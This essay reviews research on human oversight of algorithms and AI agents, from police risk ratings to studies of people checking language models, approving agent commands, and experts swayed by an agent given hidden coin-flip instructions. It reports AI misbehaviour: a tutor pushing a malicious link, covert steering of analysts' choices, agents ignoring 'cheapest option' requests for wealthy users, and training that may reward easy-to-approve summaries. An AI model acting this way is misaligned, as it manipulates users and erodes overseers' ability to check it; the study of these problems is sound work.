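Defenders of human review can also point to officials who do it well. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives staff on its child-protection hotline a risk score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, and that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records.

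Two years later, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the hotline's staff had reduced the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports sent for investigation. The gap was 9% with the staff's decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. This shows that reviewers can reduce a disparity as well as increase one, though it doesn't prove that each decision was better.

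Review also has a purpose beyond accuracy, because a person can listen to an objection, explain a decision and answer for it. This is a strong argument for a right of appeal, but it doesn't require an official to approve every result. Appeals may be a better use of reviewers' time, since people who object often have facts that the algorithm lacked.

People can appeal, however, only if they know there is something to appeal against. Victims who spoke to the New York Times rarely knew what part VioGén had played in their cases. The AI Act generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but a separate directive covers notice in police cases.

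Reviewers also need enough time. A police union says that in some parts of Spain one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Such an officer may have the legal power to change a rating but no time to call a neighbour or a school. Eticas reports that officers seemed to rely more on VioGén's ratings when the pandemic increased their workload.

Legal authority can be weak in practice too. If a commander demands a written reason for raising a rating but none for accepting it, officers will learn to accept it. They may also fear blame if they change the rating and turn out to be wrong, as Albright suggested of the judges in Kentucky. Asking for a reason in both cases would make the effort more equal, and support from a supervisor or a specialist in domestic violence would make it easier to challenge a bad rating.

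Police forces would still need to learn whether the changes help. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this, since some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment. A useful record would be kept longer and include the officer's own judgement, VioGén's rating, the final decision and the protection that followed.

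## People checking the answers and actions of language models

A police officer who reviews a risk rating could have assessed the danger to the woman without the software. But people who check language models increasingly have to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves, such as a long program or an answer to a postgraduate chemistry question.

This matters for AI safety because human ratings help shape how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. If the raters miss a mistake, training rewards it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes people's ability to evaluate answers as a fundamental limit on the method.

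An AI can do the rating instead, but it may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, therefore look for ways for people and AI to judge better together than either can alone.

### Sending uncertain questions to people

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge, reasoning or the ability to find facts, and others were about long stories. Three sets contained transcripts of an AI assistant at work, and the question was whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor chats about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link.

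About 420 people recruited online answered the questions without help from the study's AI. They were not experts in the subjects, but they could search the web. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They dropped one set of questions because the model got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and 952 to test them. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority answer.

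The simplest way to combine people and the model was routing, a form of delegation. The model gave a confidence rating for each answer, and questions rated below a threshold went to people. In some versions, people's confidence also had to exceed the model's. The best version got 69.3% right, 0.4 points more than the model alone. That is four extra questions out of 952, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

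People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect routing rule would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 77.8%. The actual rule raised it by only 0.4 points.

### Why confidence was a poor guide

A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which answers people should check. Suppose a model judges 100 transcripts, gets 77 right and reports 77% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 23 wrong answers.

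GPT-5-mini's confidence was just as uninformative on the deception transcripts. Xu and colleagues calculated it in 39 ways, and each time the chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was close to 50%. Recalibration can't solve this, because changing the percentages doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original figures contain no information about which are which.

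Elsewhere the model's confidence did give some indication of whether it was right, but when a model is unsure, a person won't necessarily do better. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and individual people 28.4%. Many of these questions were hard for everyone.

A rule based on the type of question might work better. In one set of transcripts, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address. The model was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested a router based on the content of each question. This router found more of the AI's mistakes than one based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more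 of the AI's correct answers.

### Showing people two answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions passed to them by showing them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This top-two assistance raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The result is technically synergy, but the margin is two answers out of 366.

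Most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions.

| Low-confidence questions | People alone | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's main answer was right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| The model's main answer was wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise in the second row could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check, for instance when a reader learned from them what to look for in a long story. People tended to use the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions.

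People also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Shi and colleagues therefore showed three answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, but this didn't solve the problem. In one set about lying models, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

### Splitting a question into parts

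In the third method, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answered them. People had to answer the smaller questions where the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

This method worked best for questions that required several separate facts. On 20 such questions, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model. The method also raised accuracy on long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone did equally well and passed almost none of the parts to people, so the gain came from the model.

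The method gave wrong final answers for all 17 deception transcripts. The model had split the gardening conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Answering every question correctly doesn't help if the important one is missing, so whoever divides the work also controls what the others can check. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

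### More room for improvement, but no more progress

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The majority answer among people was almost as accurate as Sonnet, an Anthropic model (62.5% against 65.3%). The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so using the human answer on those questions and Sonnet's on the rest would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

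Pairing Sonnet with a second AI was less useful than pairing it with a group of people, because its errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's. Perfect routing between the two models would have scored about three to four points lower than perfect routing between either model and people. This is a good argument against relying on AI alone to check AI, even when an AI checks more accurately than people do.

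Nobody has yet found a way to exploit the difference. The researchers tested 260 combinations of question set, AI, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

People's answers were more like Sonnet's when they saw its suggestions. When Sonnet was wrong, people were right on 36.7% of the questions without suggestions and 20.6% with them. When Sonnet was right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people who saw suggestions corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have people check its answers. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop in accuracy when Sonnet was wrong.

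### Where people added more

Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini that better raters had already classified as accurate or inaccurate. An AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority verdict among people was right on 80.6%.

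On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so giving them to people raised combined accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI help for the people who rated the uncertain sentences. Only one clearly raised accuracy: showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. With evidence-only help, routing reached 91.3% accuracy.

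Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the same pool of people took part in several rounds and their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first to 82.7% in the last. By the last round, routing cases to people without help reached 90.3% accuracy. Showing people the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

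Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was informative and people were better than the AI where it was unsure. Similarly, on the fact-finding questions in Xu and colleagues' study, people beat the model where it was least certain. Routing gained 1.6 points on those questions, the same as in the Google DeepMind study. The two studies' headline results therefore seem to differ more because of the tasks than because of the method. People can check a fact by searching for it, but have no comparable way to check an answer about advanced chemistry they don't understand.

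The evidence-only display also helps by giving people material to form their own judgement, whereas a list of answers mainly prompts them to choose one. Radiologists who see only an AI's probability don't get such material.

To help people find mistakes in code, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write criticisms of short programs produced by ChatGPT. Paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience wrote criticisms with or without a draft from CriticGPT. They were more thorough with the draft, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. However, they deleted many of its weaker comments, so their final reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's.

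Whether this is synergy depends on how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed bug. A person who removes false alarms is useful if each one wastes an hour of a programmer's time, but adds little if the aim is to catch every bug. The experiment was run in 2024 on short pieces of code, while today's agents change many files at once.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may try to run dozens or hundreds of commands in a session, and some, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo. A common safeguard is to have the agent ask a person for permission before it acts.

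According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Like the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén's ratings, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers caught six commands that the check had missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

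The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue from repeated approvals may explain the drop, but it can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may have expected such requests to be safe.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has since made the automated check the default for most of its individual and team customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test. Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for command-by-command approval to look like a good safeguard.

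Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from new users. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. By about 750 sessions the share is over 40%, according to Blockchain News. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and learned to intervene when something looks wrong. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

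### When the work looks finished

Mistakes in finished work are also easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code.

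Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking people whether they're sure would catch few of these failures. Time spent on the task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they hadn't.

Skill in programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

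A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, though these numbers are small.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) apply Bainbridge's warning about automation to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that the problem grows with use. To supervise an agent well, a person has to follow its plan, understand each action and foresee what could go wrong. But current agents produce more information than anyone can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. They also do the work that would have kept people's skills up.

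They add that training could make this worse. If a tired person approves a confident summary without reading it, and the developer records the approval as a success, the next model may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. People would then check even less, making their approvals a worse guide for training.

The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention within a session, where Anthropic's test shows a clear drop. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the claim that oversight needs skill in the task itself. It is less certain that using agents erodes that skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other automated systems, programmers' own accounts and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. None of these measures how well someone supervises an agent after a year of using one. The fall in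 detection among Polish colonoscopists also suggests a loss of skill, but it has other possible explanations. The training loop is plausible, though the researchers call it only a potential one.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to read, while an agent acts, and people have to authorise each step as it happens. The data on whether people adapt are mixed. Experienced users interrupt agents more often but were no better at finding hidden defects.

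Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these would help, but people rarely read them closely, and clearer logs don't make reviewers less tired. A third objection is that well-aligned models won't need such close supervision. The researchers reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on human approval can't be the solution if the people giving that approval have stopped checking.

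### Remedies for tired reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies and recommend using several together. Most have not yet had a direct test with agents.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own view before seeing the agent's | Mixed; it didn't help people notice a failing AI in the heart-sound trial |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | Software checks routine actions and people review important ones | The software check did far better than people in Anthropic's test |
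| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors show whether people are still checking | Anthropic's test exposed lapses this way, but didn't try to correct them |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | Better programmers found more defects, but the exercise itself is untested |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Testers caught less after many requests; whether a break restores attention is unknown |
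| Job design | Nobody who gains from an approval gives it | Reasoning about incentives |

Monitoring reviewers can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the data to judge workers' performance, and people who know someone is timing their reviews can wait longer before they click.

Choosing more carefully which decisions people review looks the most promising. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate why. Suppose a filter sends people only a few risky actions, including 90% of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer who has seen few requests catches 17% of the dangerous actions the filter sends, that is about 15% of all the dangerous actions. A reviewer who must approve everything might catch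 only 5% late in a long session.

Since even 15% is poor, an automated check should probably handle most individual commands. But Anthropic's check missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

People are probably more useful when they review an agent's plan than when they review its individual commands. Judging a command takes technical knowledge that the user may lack, but judging a plan depends largely on what the user wants, which the agent has to guess. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though nobody has measured how many of those rejections improved the result.

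## Experts making judgement calls with an AI agent

Experts working with AI agents make some decisions that have no single right answer, unlike the question of whether code contains a bug. Competent people can look at the same evidence and reach different decisions for good reasons. Nobody can score the person, the AI or the team for accuracy on these decisions, so the tests for synergy and the eight reliance patterns don't apply.

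### Two good methods, two different answers

Suppose a farming cooperative offers its members an advice service and wants to know whether it improves harvests. Some farms enrolled and others didn't. Their average harvests, in tonnes, were:

| | Before the service | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled farms | 104 | 108 |
| Other farms | 100 | 102 |

One analyst checks that the two groups have similar land and equipment, then compares their harvests afterwards. The enrolled farms are ahead by 6 tonnes, or about 6%. Another uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's harvest changed. The enrolled farms gained 4 tonnes and the others gained 2, so this analyst credits the service with 2 tonnes, or about 2%. If the cooperative will pay only for an improvement of at least 3% to 4%, the first analyst should advise it to expand the service and the second should advise it to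 stop.

Each method depends on an assumption that these figures can't test. If the enrolled farmers had always been better at farming, they would have kept their 4-tonne lead without any advice, and the second analyst is right. If they had instead had a lucky year before they enrolled, they would have fallen back level with the others at 102 tonnes without the service, so the advice added 6 tonnes. An analyst who knows farming may judge one explanation more likely.

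Other choices depend on what the cooperative wants. Harvest per hectare is a natural measure if the aim is to grow more food, while harvest per dollar spent makes more sense if the members are struggling with costs.

### A coin flip inside the agent

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested who makes the judgement calls when experts work with an AI agent. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to analyse an advice service at a fictional cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then advised the cooperative's board. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions the specialists had to make.

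| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted comparison of their yields | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | Discontinue it |

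The board wanted productivity to improve by about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. Each of the first four decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to a Chinese report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Together they could therefore determine whether the estimate met the board's threshold.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data, and it had to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the instructions, and none guessed.

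The coin flip lets the researchers measure influence without knowing the right answer. If participants had followed only their own judgement, they would have matched the agent's preference about half the time.

### What the analysts did

They matched it 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. The researchers registered four outcomes in a public plan after 17 participants had started. The effects below are in percentage points. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's preference had no effect.

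| Registered outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Choosing the final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% are two ways of reporting the same result. If 86% of people choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points.

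The second and third effects are not statistically significant. Their 95% confidence intervals, estimated from the *p*-values by assuming normally distributed errors, are roughly −1 to 35 points and −5 to 51 points, respectively. The trial therefore doesn't establish that arguing for a recommendation directly changed it, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

By the time participants reached the recommendation, though, their earlier choices had left them less to decide. If their estimate was 7% and the client wanted 4%, the recommendation was largely settled. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result needs replicating in another sample, but it is consistent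 with how the task worked. An agent can change the advice a board gets by influencing the analysis behind it, even if the agent never argues about the advice itself.

Participants who already had a view gave it up in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

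IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With 50 people, the trial could have missed small or moderate differences between groups. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, so they lacked the experience most likely to give them their own opinion about which farms enrol.

### Persuaded, or going along?

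Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The economist Alex Imas, quoted by 新智元, called this classic subconscious manipulation.

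An analyst who explains his choice of method without mentioning the agent that argued for it isn't necessarily deceiving himself. The agent argued openly and honestly, and following a good argument is reasonable. A doctor who changes a prescription after reading a convincing article will normally justify the change with the article's reasons, and may well think of the decision as her own. Also, someone who asks an analyst why he chose a method usually wants to know what is good about it.

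The participants may also have taken the agent's preference itself as evidence. A colleague who has read the data and recommends a method has presumably compared it with the alternatives. In the trial, that inference was wrong because the agent's preference was set by a coin flip, but nobody had told the participants.

Still, being persuaded doesn't show that the participants judged the methods well. The agent could argue either side successfully, so many of them would probably have reached the opposite conclusion if the coin had landed the other way. An expert who hears the best case for one option doesn't know how strong the case for the other is, and the participants often didn't ask for the other case, though they could have.

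Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say how many people the agent persuaded and how many just went along with it. A further trial could distinguish the two groups by having some agents state a preference without reasons and others argue equally well for both options before stating one. People who were going along would follow a preference given without reasons, while people who responded to arguments would follow the agent's preference less once they had heard both sides. Either way, following the agent here differs from automation bias as researchers usually measure it, because the participants who did so made no identifiable error.

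The agent may have improved the parts of the work that have right answers. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 says they chose to, so this is weak evidence of how much the agent helped. If the benefit is real, a manager who checks only for errors will see better work and have no reason to notice that the agent also settled the judgement calls.

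### One opinion, many offices

A persuasive human adviser can influence one client just as much, but an AI agent can give the same advice to many more people. Suppose 100 teams study similar programmes and would split evenly between two methods without an agent. If they all use an agent that favours the first method, and follow it as often as these analysts did, 86 will choose that method. Readers of their reports will see what looks like a strong professional consensus, though most of it comes from the agent's preference.

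When teams disagree less, readers lose useful information. If half the teams find a 2% improvement and half find 6%, readers learn that the answer depends on the method. When nearly all the teams use the same method, the result looks more certain than it is, and averaging the studies doesn't help because they share an assumption.

This could happen without anyone giving the agent secret instructions. When the researchers tested an agent with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Those options may be sensible defaults for most problems, but they will be wrong for some, and a different team is less likely to catch the error if its agent has the same defaults.

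Jana Lasser and colleagues at the University of Graz were not surprised by the result. Researchers have long known that analysts' choices can determine what a study finds, which is why journals ask who paid for it. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) builds on this to suggest that a government could steer its officials' work through the instructions it gives their AI agents. The overall pattern of decisions could shift even if no official followed the agent every time.

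Lasser also points out that the task was low-stakes and fairly value-neutral. People may resist more when a decision matters to them or the agent's preference conflicts with their own convictions. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers had told the agent to take a side, so 86% is not an estimate of how often experts defer in ordinary work.

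### What domain expertise still adds

Experience made no clear difference to how far the analysts followed the agent, but it does seem to help people get useful work from one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to attribute the decisions in each session to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

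The model also rated how well each person understood the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. "Verified success" meant that the person appeared to have achieved their aim and that there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

| | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
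| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject seems almost as useful as mastery. Being a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

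These figures come from comparing sessions of similar kind and value, but they may still overstate the benefit of expertise. The model's ratings of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice.

The 70% figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because it counts who gave each instruction, which doesn't show where the idea came from. A user who types "use difference-in-differences" may be choosing it from experience or repeating a suggestion the agent made ten minutes earlier. In the trial, the analysts formally made every decision, but the agent's preference predicted most of them.

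People may also have less time to form their own ideas. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers at Anthropic now give autonomy and judgement more weight relative to technical expertise. But judgement usually depends on knowing the subject, and the usage data suggest that people without that knowledge get much less from an agent.

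### Can agents judge which experiments are worth running?

Researchers often call the ability to choose promising questions "taste". An experiment isn't worth much if everybody already knows how it will turn out, and a researcher with a limited budget has to guess which of many possible experiments will teach her something.

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) tested this ability in October 2026 with six AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model read seven new papers about language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once alone and once as a team of several copies. The model set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another AI then tried to run all of them, including the lowest-ranked, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

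The auditors and two other AI judges rated 194 of the agents' 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper with ideas that reviewers thought few researchers would have listed.

The agents did less well at choosing among the ideas. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The agents' reading of the code and literature therefore did not detectably improve their forecasts.

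Even what counted as success depended on a judgement call. Four of the agents tested much the same idea on one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of these agents had set their success threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

The agents also tended to suggest similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models wrote the same experiment first every time, whether they worked alone or in teams. If many laboratories let similar agents choose their experiments, they could all test the same thing.

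No human researchers took part, so the test can't show that people choose better. AI models also decided what counted as valuable, and their judgements aren't necessarily correct. The test is still good evidence that producing worthwhile ideas and picking the best of them are separate abilities. A researcher with a small budget most needs the ability to pick. Kanke notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, assessed four leading AI companies and saw no sign that they left their research agendas or budgets to agents.

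### When the agent's aims replace the user's

In the farming trial, the agent had no information about what the analysts valued. Agents that manage someone's email or shopping have much more of this information, but they don't always use it in the person's interest.

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for imaginary users. Eight of the underlying models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even when the requests were identical. They could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase. Claude Opus 4.8, the model the analysts had used, showed the largest effect.

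Some agents took the user's wealth into account even when told to find the cheapest option. Without that instruction, this could be a reasonable guess about taste, since a richer traveller may well prefer a more expensive direct flight. But here the user had already decided what mattered, and the agent only had to search. Hiding the user's financial details largely removed the difference between richer and poorer users, while hiding other details left it unchanged or made it worse.

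An assistant can also displace someone's values by making value judgements for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). In some, the assistant passed firm moral judgement on a user's partner or relative, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, but the rate was higher when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so training a model on user ratings could make the problem worse. The transcripts can't show how the users would have acted without the assistant.

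Agreement on a decision can also hide a disagreement about values. Suppose an analyst wants to measure yield per dollar because the cooperative's members are in debt, and the agent recommends the same measure because published studies often use it. If the members pay off their debts, only the analyst has a reason to reconsider. Someone who had adopted the agent's reason would not know that anything relevant had changed.

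### Keeping the choices open

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. KIberblick recommends that people write down which way they lean before they type a prompt. That would at least leave a record of whether they changed their view after consulting the agent. It may not preserve many independent judgements, since most of the analysts who already had a view gave it up when the agent disagreed. In the heart-sound trial, committing to an answer first also didn't help people notice that the AI was failing.

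Turner would give the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives, which an agent can work out quickly. Four decisions with two options each produce 16 possible analyses. An analyst could have the agent run all of them and tell the board how many exceed its threshold. If 15 do, the judgement calls hardly matter, but if eight do, the board should know before it spends the money that the conclusion depends on them.

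An analyst who runs all 16 versions still needs judgement, because some may rest on much less believable assumptions than others. But running them all separates the choices that need the analyst's knowledge from those that depend on the client's aims. For example, the analyst can defend a view about whether the enrolled farmers had just been lucky, but can ask the board whether a large farm should count for more than a small one, because that depends on whom the service is for.
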